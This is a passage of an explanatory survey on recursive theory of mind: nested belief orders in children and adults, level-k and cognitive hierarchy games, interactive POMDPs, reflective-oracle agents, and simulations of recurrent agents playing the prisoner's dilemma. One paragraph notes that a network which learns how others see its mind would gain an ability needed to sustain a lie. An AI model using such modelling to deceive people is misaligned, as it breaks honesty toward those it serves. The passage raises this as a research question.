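# Recursive theory of mind in artificial agents, and whether simple recurrent networks can learn it

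## What is recursive theory of mind, and why ask whether a simple network can learn it?

Theory of mind is the capacity to represent another agent's goals, beliefs or abilities and to use that representation to predict or influence what the agent does. It is recursive when the attributed belief is itself about someone's mind, as when Ann thinks about what Bob thinks Carol knows, or about what Bob thinks Ann knows. Psychologists have tested the capacity in children since the early 1980s, and designers of artificial agents have written forms of it into their programs since the 2000s. A newer question is whether a general-purpose neural network could learn it from reward alone. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) raised this question in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, after finding that such networks learn something simpler about their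 partners.

### Counting the orders

*Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes a typical test for children, a story that illustrates zero-, first- and second-order reasoning. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla, who got none, moves it to the toy box. Noting that the chocolate is in the toy box is zero-order reasoning, because it is about the world and attributes no thoughts to anyone. Predicting that Murat will go to the drawer takes a first-order attribution, because it depends on his belief, now false, about where the chocolate is. Later in the story, we learn that Murat walked past the window and saw Ayla at the toy box, and that she did not notice him. Murat now knows where the chocolate is, but Ayla thinks that he thinks it is in the drawer. Understanding this takes a second-order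 attribution, because it means attributing to Ayla a belief about Murat's belief.

The order is the number of nested mental states that the thinker attributes, not counting the thinker's own thought. O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) point out in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* that most studies of adults include the thinker's own state, so that "I think that Mary thinks" makes two levels, while studies of children leave it out and count one. The orders below follow the convention used in studies of children. The order also depends on who is thinking. If Murat realises that Ayla did not notice him at the window, he can think "she thinks I think it's in the drawer", which is second-order for Murat. A reader who attributes that whole thought to Murat is reasoning at third order.

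Work on artificial agents has its own numbering convention. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) number the "depth of mentalizing" from minus one. At minus one, an agent considers only its own policy, its rule for choosing actions. At zero it also considers its partner's policy, and at one it considers what the partner believes about the agent's policy. By the count used for children, the partner's belief is not second-order, even though it is about the agent itself, because a policy is a rule of behaviour and not a state of mind.

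When two people are about to collide in a corridor, one might think, "She expects me to go left." This attributes one mental state to her, an expectation about my movement. She could have formed it from habit, having watched me go left every morning, without any view of my mind. The thought "She thinks I know the door is locked" is second-order because it attributes to her a belief about another mental state, my knowledge. Beliefs about ability are like expectations about movement. If a colleague thinks I am slow, that belief is about my speed, not my mind. A model of another person's view of oneself is therefore second-order only when that view is about one's mental states, rather than one's next action or ability.

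Child psychologists seem to draw the line in the same place. In a story about a boy, Peter, who has secretly seen the puppy he will get for his birthday, *Early Language Competencies and Advanced Measures of Mental State Understanding* classes "Does Mum know that Peter saw the dog?" as a first-order question. It asks what she knows about an event. But it can be hard to tell from a child's answer which kind of reasoning the child used. The usual second-order question about the chocolate is "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look?", which on its face is about an action. A child will answer "the drawer" whether they reason that Ayla thinks Murat doesn't know the chocolate was moved, or only that she expects people to go back to where they left things.

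### How deep people go

Children begin to pass first-order tests with spoken stories at about four. They pass second-order tests later, between five and seven according to Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017) in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*.

It is hard to tell from the original chocolate story what goes wrong in the meantime, because "the toy box" is the wrong answer both for a child who ignores everyone's beliefs and for a child who considers only Murat's belief. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge therefore changed the story so that the mother finds the chocolate while both children are away and moves it again, to the TV stand. In this version, each order of reasoning leads to a different answer: the TV stand for zero-order, the toy box for first-order and the drawer for second-order. They tested 72 children aged five and six, and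 only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order, so most errors came from considering Murat's belief but not the other child's belief about it. Earlier evidence was mixed. One study of seven-year-olds had also found first-order errors, while preliminary results from another, with five- and six-year-olds, had shown mostly zero-order answers.

The same researchers had predicted the pattern from a computer model that responds to a wrong answer by trying a strategy one order higher. A rival model, which used reinforcement learning to weaken whatever strategy had just failed, did not predict it. This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it may seem, because both models choose among strategies that the researchers supplied. The harder problem is how a learner acquires a second-order strategy in the first place.

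Limited memory may be one thing that holds children back. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge tested 89 Turkish children aged four to eight and found that the main predictor of second-order success was complex working memory. They measured it with a listening task that requires children to process material in sequence as well as remember it. Understanding doubly embedded relative clauses ("the monkey that is pushing a sheep that is pushing a monkey") also correlated with success, but predicted it less well. They propose that a child works through a nested belief as a series of simple statements: John knows where the chocolate is, Mary does not know that he knows, Mary knows where he put it before, so Mary thinks he will look there. The child has to store each result in memory before the next step, and only practice compresses the series into a single rule.

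Estimates of how many levels adults can follow have fallen. O'Grady and colleagues tested 66 students on filmed and narrated stories and concluded that people can follow at least seven. In *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) found that a participant who followed only part of the chain would still get the right answer to more than half the questions in that study and a similar one. Their own participants scored 80% on five-level questions of the older type, but 17% on new stories that blocked most of these shortcuts, where guessing would give 14%. A second group, with a £10 bonus, encouragement to use pen and paper, and a run of easier questions leading up to the hard one, reached 45%. Even in that group, most people were right at the first two levels but not beyond, which is consistent with economic games,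 where players usually reason one or two steps ahead.

A more recent pilot in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this. People answered 41.7% of fourth-order questions correctly when the story allowed a simpler way to reach the answer, and 6.7% when it did not. The pilot used only three stories, which participants could not reread, so forgetting may explain some of the errors. Still, one or two orders is a much safer estimate than seven of what adults can manage without help.

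Part of the reason is that the number of combinations of mental states that someone might have to tell apart grows quickly. Wilson and colleagues count AL × (AL − L)^(R−1) combinations for A agents, L possible locations and R levels. In a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places, there are 4 combinations at the first level and 64 at the fifth. With a third player, there are 1,536 at the fifth level.

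### What the ability is good for

Deception is the clearest case. To keep up a lie, a child has to reason about what the listener knows about what the child knows. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge describe a boy who has secretly eaten some forbidden chocolates. When his mother comes back into the room, he tells her that he does not like the ones with nuts. He has failed to keep track of what she may learn about what he knows.

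Honest communication may also need recursive theory of mind. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, which Wilson and colleagues discuss, a hearer has to recognise what the speaker thinks, that she intends to convey it, and that she intends him to recognise that intention. Teaching is similar when a pupil asks why the teacher chose an example and the teacher chooses it with that question in mind, but a teacher who only needs to know what the pupil has not yet grasped needs only a first-order model. Managing a reputation takes a second-order model when the reputation is a belief about intentions, such as honesty, but not when it is a belief about an ability, such as speed.

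Wagner and colleagues argue, from experiments on people and other animals, that cooperating agents can get by with very shallow models of each other and rely on shared norms instead. Deeper models help in competition, where a shallow reasoner may miss another's malice. But they also take more time and energy, and in a cooperative task they can do harm by leading an agent to suspect plots that do not exist. There is therefore no general pressure towards higher-order reasoning. Whether it helps depends on the other agents involved, which directly affects what a network could learn from reward.

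### Recurrent networks and learning from reward

A recurrent network is a neural network that carries a vector of numbers from one time step to the next. At each step it combines the new observation oₜ with the old vector hₜ₋₁ to produce a new one:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The vector hₜ is the hidden state, which serves as the network's working memory. In the agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues, the choice of action depends on hₜ alone. A feed-forward network has no such vector and processes each observation separately, so it cannot tell a fast partner from a slow one if that requires observations from several moments.

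Simple recurrent networks tend to lose old information as new information arrives, and the two common designs deal with this through gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for itself at every step. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, each entry of the hidden state changes according to

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × cₜ

where cₜ is a candidate value that the network computes from the new observation and the old state. With the gate zₜ near 0 the old value survives, and with zₜ near 1 the candidate replaces it. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, does much the same job with a second memory vector and separate gates for erasing, writing and reading. The GRU in the 2025 study had a hidden state of 128 numbers. Nothing in either design refers to other agents. A number that stays high while the partner is slow is, to the network, the same sort of thing as a number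 that stays high while the soup is cooking.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights, the fixed-size set of numbers that defines f and the policy, so that actions which lead to more reward become more likely. In model-free reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't give the learner a model of the world or of other agents, or ask it to build one. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their agent only to maximise the expected sum of task rewards, averaged over a population of partners, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. They contrast this with *Machine Theory of Mind*, earlier work by Rabinowitz and others that explicitly trains specialised components to infer what other agents are like. The weights stay fixed after training, so the hidden state has to hold whatever the agent works out about a new partner during an episode.

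### The open question

The 2025 experiments concerned representations of partners' abilities at cooking tasks. In May of that year, Mon-Williams and colleagues listed the simplicity of these representations among the limitations of their work. They wrote that people also use "hierarchical representations that deal with how others are perceiving them in turn". They left open whether simple, general architectures like theirs can acquire such capabilities, and which environmental conditions that would require.

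The phrase about how others perceive an agent has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, a network's hidden state would only need to record that its partner thinks it is slow or expects it to fetch the onions. That would be a first-order model of how the partner sees the network. The word "hierarchical" suggests the stronger reading, on which the network would have to represent what its partner believes about the network's information or goals, for instance that the partner wrongly thinks the network has seen the empty shelf. Evidence that a network meets the weaker standard would be interesting, but it would not settle whether the network meets the stronger one.

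Researchers disagree about where such abilities come from. Some think they need dedicated machinery. For humans, some theorists have proposed a specialised mental module that handles the nested intentions in communication. Wilson and colleagues concede that their findings might not apply to such a module, since it could be inaccessible to the deliberate reasoning they tested. Other researchers credit general learning under social pressure. The psychologists Heyes and Frith have compared learning to read minds with learning to read print. *Why reading minds is not like reading words* replies that writing is about 5,000 years old, while no known population of healthy adults lacks the basic ability to ascribe beliefs and desires. But this universality is weaker evidence for dedicated machinery than it seems, because every child also grows up among people who respond to what they think the child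 is thinking.

A recurrent network trained on reward is a cleaner test than a child because we can check that its architecture has no dedicated module for theory of mind. If such a network learned to represent how its partners see its mind, then a dedicated module would be unnecessary in principle, even if humans have one. Developers could also produce this ability unintentionally, by training agents with the right partners. That matters because the ability is one of the things an agent needs to sustain a lie. If these networks cannot learn it, anyone who wants an agent that keeps track of how people see it will have to build the ability in or train for it directly.

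A negative answer would be much harder to establish. A network may fail because its architecture cannot learn recursive theory of mind, or because nothing in its environment rewarded learning it. *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously even for first-order theory of mind. In a simple formal model, a mindreader with limited resources often does best to track which facts another agent also knows, without representing the contents of that agent's beliefs at all. A network that did the same would be using its memory sensibly, and its failure to go deeper would show little about what it could have learned with more demanding partners.

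## How are beliefs about beliefs written down, and where does the recursion end?

To give an agent nested beliefs, a designer has to write them in a form that a program can calculate with. Economists developed the simplest notation, for games played once, and computer scientists developed a richer one for agents that act and observe over many steps. In both notations, if Ann's model of Bob includes Bob's model of Ann, which includes her model of him, the description never ends unless something stops it.

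### Levels of reasoning in a small game

Economists write beliefs about beliefs as level-k reasoning. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game that makes the levels easy to see. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

A level-0 player follows a simple rule and makes no prediction about the other player. Here the natural rule is to ask for 20, the largest certain amount. A level-1 player expects the other to do that and asks for 19, hoping for 39 in total. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and asks for 18, and a level-3 player expects a level-2 opponent and asks for 17. In general, a level-k player chooses the best response to a player of level k − 1.

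Each level is one higher than the corresponding order of theory of mind. At level 1, Ann only predicts what Bob will do. At level 2, she thinks "he expects me to ask for 20", which attributes one mental state to him. Beliefs about beliefs first appear at level 3, where she thinks "he thinks that I expect him to ask for 20".

Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students who had not studied game theory. Of these, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. The remaining 20% asked for less, but mostly described their choice as a guess. Only one student explained a request for 16 as a fourth step of reasoning. Since level 3 takes two nested mental states, the result agrees with the estimate of one or two orders for unaided adults. The game also makes the next step about as easy as it could be. A player does not have to be sure of the opponent's level, because 18 is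 still the best request if only 52.5% of the others ask for 19.

Level-k reasoning has an odd feature. A level-3 player has worked out what players at levels 0 and 1 would do, yet assumes that nobody is like that. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that a player at step k expects a mixture of all the lower steps. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

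f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

A player at step k knows the true proportions of the players below and ignores everyone else, so the share that she expects at step h is

g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

Camerer and colleagues found that a mean between 1 and 2 accounts for the results of nearly 100 games, and they suggest 1.5 as a general value. If the mean is 1.5 and step-0 players ask for 20, the money game works out as follows.

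| Level | Level-k player expects | and asks for | Cognitive hierarchy player expects | and asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 20 | nothing | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 40% ask 20, 60% ask 19 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 28% ask 20, 41% ask 19, 31% ask 18 | 18 |

A step-3 player who asks for 18 gets an average of 18 + 0.41 × 20, or about 26 shekels, while asking for 17 brings only about 23. The step-3 player therefore makes the same request as the shallower one. Arad and Rubinstein estimated a higher mean, 2.36, for their students. At that mean, step-3 and step-4 players both ask for 17, so an observer who sees only the request could not tell them apart.

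The students' explanations did not support the cognitive hierarchy, though a student who wrote "most people will ask for 19" may also have had in mind a minority that she didn't mention. In theory, the hierarchy has the attractive property that the beliefs of players at steps k and k + 1 become almost identical as k grows, so another step of thinking eventually earns a player nothing more.

### Putting the other agent into the state of the world

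Players in these games choose once and observe nothing. An agent that acts over time also has to work out how each new event changes what the others believe. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) shows how to do this with the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP).

An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. In the standard example, the tiger game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening for a growl loses 1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is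 better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. A single growl raises its confidence from 50% to 85%, which is still below that threshold.

In the two-player version, Ann and Bob play side by side. Each hears growls separately, and if either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door before the next step. Bob's moves do not affect Ann's reward directly, but once he has opened a door, the growls she heard earlier no longer help her locate the tiger. She may hear a door creak when he opens it, though this signal is unreliable too. Ann therefore needs to predict when Bob will open a door, which depends on where he thinks the tiger is.

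In a plain POMDP, Ann has to treat Bob as noise, for example as something that opens each door 10% of the time whatever has happened so far. In an I-POMDP, Ann's belief covers pairs of things, the physical state and a model of Bob:

interactive state = (s, m), with s in S and m in M

S is the set of physical states and M is the set of possible models of Bob. A model may be a fixed rule, such as "chooses at random", or what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call an intentional model, which combines Bob's belief, possible actions, senses and preferences with the assumption that he chooses rationally. Intentional models create the recursion, because Bob's belief may itself cover pairs of a physical state and a model of Ann.

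After each step, Ann calculates a new belief b′ from her old belief b. In a slightly simplified notation, which leaves out her own action because she knows it, the rule is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(a | m) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(o | s′, a) × U(m′ | m, a, s′)

The sum runs over all the old pairs (s, m) and all of Bob's possible actions a, and the sign ∝ means that Ann rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For each pair, she solves Bob's decision problem to get P(a | m), the probability that he takes action a. T is the probability that the world then moves from s to s′, and O is the probability of Ann's own observation, o. To compute the last factor, U, she updates Bob's belief for each observation he might have made. Ann's belief update therefore contains an update of Bob's belief, and if Bob has a model of Ann, his update contains another one.

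Suppose Ann has no idea where the tiger is and knows that Bob doesn't either. She listens, and works out that Bob, who gives each side a 50% chance, will listen too and will then be 85% sure that the tiger is on one particular side. Before she accounts for her own observation, she gives a probability of 0.425 to the tiger being on the left and Bob thinking it is probably there, and 0.075 to it being on the left and Bob thinking it is probably on the right. The probabilities for a tiger on the right mirror these. Then she hears a growl on the left and no creak.

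| Tiger | Bob leans | Before Ann's observation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | right | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | left | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | right | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Ann is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. She also thinks there is a 74.5% chance that Bob considers the left more likely, although she has not seen or heard him do anything. Her evidence about where the tiger is is also evidence about what Bob believes, because she knows that he is listening to the same tiger.

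The gain in prediction can be large. In another example, Ann starts with no information about Bob's belief, then listens and hears a growl and no creak. With two steps left, she can predict with about 97% probability that he will listen, whereas under the plain POMDP he still has a one in five chance of opening a door. The I-POMDP does not always help, though. The two methods perform equally well in a one-step game. In a two-step game the I-POMDP does better, but only because Ann takes into account how many moves Bob has left, and tracking his belief starts to help only at three steps.

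To make the calculation finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats everyone else as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, as Ann does in the examples above. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on up to a level l that the designer chooses.

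### What nesting costs

Suppose Ann considers ten candidate models of Bob. To predict him, she has to solve the decision problem of each one. If she is a level-1 agent, this means solving ten ordinary POMDPs. If she is a level-2 agent, each of the ten candidate Bobs considers ten candidate Anns, which makes 100. With M candidates at each level, a level-l agent has M^l problems to solve at the bottom, so ten candidates lead to 1,000 problems at level 3 and 100,000 at level 5. A second opponent, also with ten candidates, would double the base to 20. Solving even one POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

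This count is naive because it assumes that every candidate has its own list. If all the candidates at a level share the same ten models at the level below, a program can solve each model once and reuse the answer, so the total grows by only ten per level. But the lists grow as the game proceeds. In the tiger game, Bob can make six observations in one step (a growl on either side, combined with a creak on the left, a creak on the right or silence), so each step can turn one candidate belief into as many as six.

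The number of possible plans grows even faster. A two-step plan specifies a first action and then one action for each of the six observations. With three possible actions, there are 3^7 = 2,187 two-step plans and 3^43 three-step plans, which is more than 10^20. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists the size of the belief space and the growth of plans as separate "curses", and adds a "curse of nested reasoning" that makes both worse.

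Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace the full set of beliefs with a limited number of sampled guesses, and do the same at each lower level. In an ordinary method of this type, the program moves each guess forward in time and then favours those that fit the latest observation. Their version makes the belief space easier to handle, but they note that it does not reduce the number of plans.

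### The same number can mean different things

Researchers who write "level 1" or "first order" may mean different depths, depending on their tradition.

| Tradition | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of children | the thinker's own view of the world | a belief or goal of someone else | a belief about a belief or goal |
| Most studies of adults | (not used) | the thinker's own thought | a thought about someone else's thought |
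| Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | a fixed rule, with no prediction | a best response to the fixed rule | a best response to someone who predicts the fixed rule |
| I-POMDP | a belief about the physical world, with others as noise | a belief about the other's belief about the world | a belief about the other's belief about one's own belief |
| Depth of mentalizing | the partner's policy | the partner's beliefs about one's own policy | the partner's beliefs about one's beliefs about the partner's policy |

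A level-0 agent in an I-POMDP makes a best response to random behaviour, which economists call level 1. Level l of an I-POMDP therefore corresponds to level l + 1 in level-k reasoning, and to order l in studies of children. The depth of mentalizing, which starts at minus one, usually matches the I-POMDP level but can differ by one. For example, child psychologists class the Sally–Anne test, a false-belief story much like the one about the chocolate, as first-order, but Wagner and colleagues place it at depth zero because Sally has no thoughts about the person watching her.

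### Cutting the regress off

Level-k reasoning, the cognitive hierarchy and the finite I-POMDP all end the recursion by fixing a lowest level. This is the simplest solution, but it means that every agent assumes it thinks further ahead than everyone it meets. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption for people because people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill. When they let players recognise others who think the same number of steps ahead, the predictions fitted the data less well.

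The same assumption is a weakness in an artificial agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concede that an agent with a fixed level can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. They do not think a designer could solve this by raising the level without limit, because a perfectly rational agent would need a complete model of an opponent who has a complete model of the agent. They compare this self-reference to the kind behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. Researchers have simulated agents with fixed levels to study how much an extra level helps in practice against particular opponents.

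### A belief that everyone can compute

Some programs for poker and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, avoid nested beliefs. They track a public belief, which is the probability of each possible combination of hidden cards given only what all players have seen.

In a simplified poker game, Ann's card is high or low with equal probability. Everyone knows that she always bets with a high card and bets one time in three with a low one. If she bets, the probability that her card is high is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3), or 75%. Bob believes this, Ann, who knows her card, knows that he believes it, and Bob knows that she knows. A single calculation gives the answer at every order, so nobody has to represent the orders one by one. In a real card game, Bob could also infer something about Ann's hand from his own, because they draw from the same deck. Ann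 can still work out what he would believe with each hand he might hold.

The method requires that the players' strategies be common knowledge and that the important events happen in public. If Bob wrongly thinks that Ann never bluffs, he will be certain that her card is high, while she thinks he puts the probability at 75%. The public belief contains nothing that would reveal the mistake. In the tiger game, each player hears growls and creaks privately. Ann and Bob could still compute a shared probability for everything that might have happened, but no public event would ever narrow it down. A public belief thus removes the need for nested reasoning where there is little room for misunderstanding, whereas the second-order tests for children are about false beliefs about beliefs.

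### Predictions that fit one another

A regress also ends if everyone's predictions are correct. In the money game, thinking further ahead only repeats a cycle of requests. The best answer to 20 is 19, the best answer to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best answer is 20 again. If players instead mix their requests, asking for 20 with a probability of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each, then each of these requests earns 20 shekels on average. A request for 17, for example, earns 17 + 0.15 × 20. Nobody gains by thinking another step ahead, so the step at which a player stops no longer matters. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others.

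Equilibrium describes where the reasoning could stop, but it does not explain how agents get there. In equilibrium, half of the requests would be for 15 or 16, but only 7% of Arad and Rubinstein's students made those requests. People can get closer to equilibrium with practice, as in the "beauty contest" game, where players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average. The equilibrium is 0. Camerer and colleagues report that groups usually average between 20 and 35 at first and move close to 0 when they play repeatedly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also object to equilibrium as a guide for agents because a game may have several equilibria, and none of them specifies what to do when the other player is not following it.

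Learning could supply the missing explanation. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. If the truth is on the list with some positive weight, which game theorists call having a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities. Two such agents would come to predict each other correctly. But the lists are hard to write, because Ann's best strategy depends on her list of hypotheses about Bob and may not be on Bob's list about her. Bob can add it, but that changes his own best strategy, which may now be missing from Ann's list. If she adds it, her strategy changes again. The lists must therefore include, from the start, the strategies of agents who use those same lists.

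### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to construct such lists in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own decisions as separate. Their "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. A universe λ gives probabilities for both the agent's next action and its next observation, so the agent predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment's.

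The agent then learns from its own actions. Let w(λ) be the current weight of a universe, and let ρ be the agent's overall prediction, averaged over all universes by weight. When the agent takes action a after history h, the new weight is

w′(λ) = w(λ) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

It then updates the weights in the same way for the next observation. Suppose there are only two universes, with equal weight. In one, the agent and its opponent each cooperate with a probability of 90%; in the other, each cooperates with a probability of 10%. After the agent cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises from 50% to 90%, and the predicted chance that the opponent cooperates rises from 50% to 82%. The agent's action is evidence about what kind of agents live in this universe, but it does not cause the opponent to cooperate.

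In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the embedded agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would object that the choice has no effect on the copy, and would defect. Self-prediction does not settle this dispute, since Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the causal rule could also be built on the same predictions.

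Meulemans and colleagues want the list of universes to include every one that a computer could simulate. They treat each universe as a computer program and give shorter programs more weight. But no ordinary program can weigh up all of these programs and plan on the result, as their agent does. A universe that contains two such agents is therefore missing from both agents' lists, and the grain of truth is lost.

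They deal with this with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers no program could compute alone. With the usual kind of oracle, the regress would continue, because questions about programs that use the oracle would need a second, stronger oracle, and so on. A reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015, answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle. The questions have the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?"

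A program could seemingly create a paradox by querying such an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then doing the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly q, here one half. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Similarly, in the money game, no fixed request was stable but a random mixture was.

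With a reflective oracle, an agent that reasons about all the programs on the list is a program with access to the oracle, so it is on the list too. Meulemans and colleagues also define an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the agent's own overall prediction ρ, an average over programs that can consult ρ. They prove that a consistent version exists, but all agents must share the same starting weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

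"Infinite-order theory of mind" follows from the grain of truth. If the true universe is on the agent's list, its predictions converge on what really happens. That universe includes other agents who are predicting the agent, and their predictions also converge on the truth. Ann's predictions of Bob therefore come to allow correctly for his predictions of her, for his allowance for her predictions of him, and so on at every order. Unlike an agent in an I-POMDP, she does not go through these orders one at a time. "Infinite-order" describes how well the predictions fit together. The theorem concerns predictions of actions and observations, and does not imply that Ann's memory has a separate entry for what Bob thinks she thinks.

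The guarantee holds only in the limit of a long history, and only for situations that actually arise. An agent that wrongly believes a move would be disastrous may never try it, and so may never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed strategies, however poor, there are starting beliefs under which each agent considers its own strategy the best response and never sees evidence against it.

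This mathematics describes ideal agents that nobody could build, because each agent has to weigh infinitely many programs and consult an oracle that no computer can implement exactly. Some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning that a program could approach the right answers through repeated revisions but could not in general detect when it had finished. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agent is a useful idealisation of current foundation models, which also predict actions and observations with a single network. However, a trained network has no oracle, and the possibilities it can represent may not include anything like the true universe.

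They are more critical of model-free reinforcement learning, which they consider insufficient when agents have partly conflicting interests. They object that it improves a policy on past data as if the environment did not change, while the other agents are learning too. This objection is much weaker when a designer trains a network against partners whose policies are fixed. Such partners may adapt to the network within an episode, but their rules for adapting stay the same, so past episodes remain a fair guide to future ones.

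## When does a higher order help an agent that has it built in?

Researchers can test whether a higher order of theory of mind earns more reward by programming agents with known orders of theory of mind, having them play one another and comparing their scores. They don't need to ask whether any network would learn the higher order.

### Bob and Alice

Taiji and Ikegami's *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998) used recurrent networks in an early simulation of this kind. It had two kinds of player, Bob and Alice, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

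Bob has a recurrent network that takes his last move and predicts his opponent's next one. He retrains it after every round, giving less weight to older rounds. To choose a move, he predicts the replies to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of his next ten moves and picks the sequence with the highest total score.

Alice assumes that her opponent is a Bob, who has a network that predicts her moves from his. She trains a similar network and treats it as his image of her. For each possible sequence of her own next moves, she then uses this image to work out what Bob would do. Because this is much more work, she plans only four moves ahead.

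Bob is a zero-order reasoner because he predicts behaviour without attributing any thoughts. Alice is first-order because she attributes one mental state to her opponent, his expectation of what she will do. She therefore models how her opponent sees her only in the weaker sense. Her network did not learn to take this perspective, because Taiji and Ikegami chose what each network would represent and wrote the planning procedure themselves. The networks learned by correcting their predictions, not from reward.

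Bob did well against opponents with fixed rules. Against tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, he learned to cooperate and kept it up for at least 100 rounds. Against a more forgiving rule that defects only after two defections in a row, he learned to defect every other round, which goes unpunished.

Two Bobs did much worse. Each started out believing that the other was playing tit for tat, but their cooperation soon broke down, and after 210 rounds of complicated play both defected every time. With smaller networks, which tend to oversimplify the opponent, they reached this point after only 90 rounds.

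Two Alices also ended up defecting against each other, despite the extra order. Each began by believing that the other saw her as a tit-for-tat player and would therefore tolerate an occasional defection, so both defected. They sometimes cooperated to try to "educate" each other, but eventually gave up.

When Alice played Bob, her assumption about him was correct, and the two partly cooperated for 50 rounds, with Alice defecting as often as Bob would tolerate. Then her model of herself drifted away from Bob's model of her. Many networks can fit the same history of moves but predict different next moves, so two players who learn from identical data can end up with different models. Once Alice misjudged what Bob expected of her, he began to defect, and this pair also ended in permanent defection.

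Taiji and Ikegami point out that neither player can model itself. Bob changes his strategy after every round in response to his opponent, so he has no fixed strategy to model. Alice can model Bob, but modelling herself would start an infinite regress. Like an interactive POMDP with a fixed level, she avoids this by assuming that her opponent is simpler than she is. That assumption is wrong when she plays another Alice.

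These results describe individual games, not averages over many, so they cannot show how much Alice's extra order helped her. The slide into defection also depended on how the players learned. In a related simulation, players modelled each other with simple automata and could stop learning once a model was nearly perfect. Several cooperative outcomes were then stable, including some that depended on the players misunderstanding each other.

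### Taking the opponent's place

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, at the University of Groningen, have since measured the value of each order more systematically. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), they asked whether competition could explain why humans evolved higher-order theory of mind. They wrote agents of orders zero to four, numbered as in studies of children.

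A zero-order agent predicts that its opponent will keep doing what it has mostly done so far. A higher-order agent also puts itself in the opponent's place and works out what it would do there using one order less. Suppose Ann and her opponent are playing rock-paper-scissors and both have mostly played paper.

| Order | Ann's reasoning | Her prediction | Her move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He usually plays paper. | paper | scissors |
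| 1 | He expects paper from me and will try to beat it. | scissors | rock |
| 2 | He thinks I expect paper from him, so he expects scissors from me. | rock | paper |
| 3 | He thinks I expect him to answer my paper with scissors, so he expects rock from me. | paper | scissors |

A second-order Ann can make the first three of these predictions and has to decide which to trust. She gives each order above zero a confidence c between 0 and 1, and uses it to adjust her beliefs about his next move, starting from her zero-order beliefs. The adjusted probability of the move that an order predicts is

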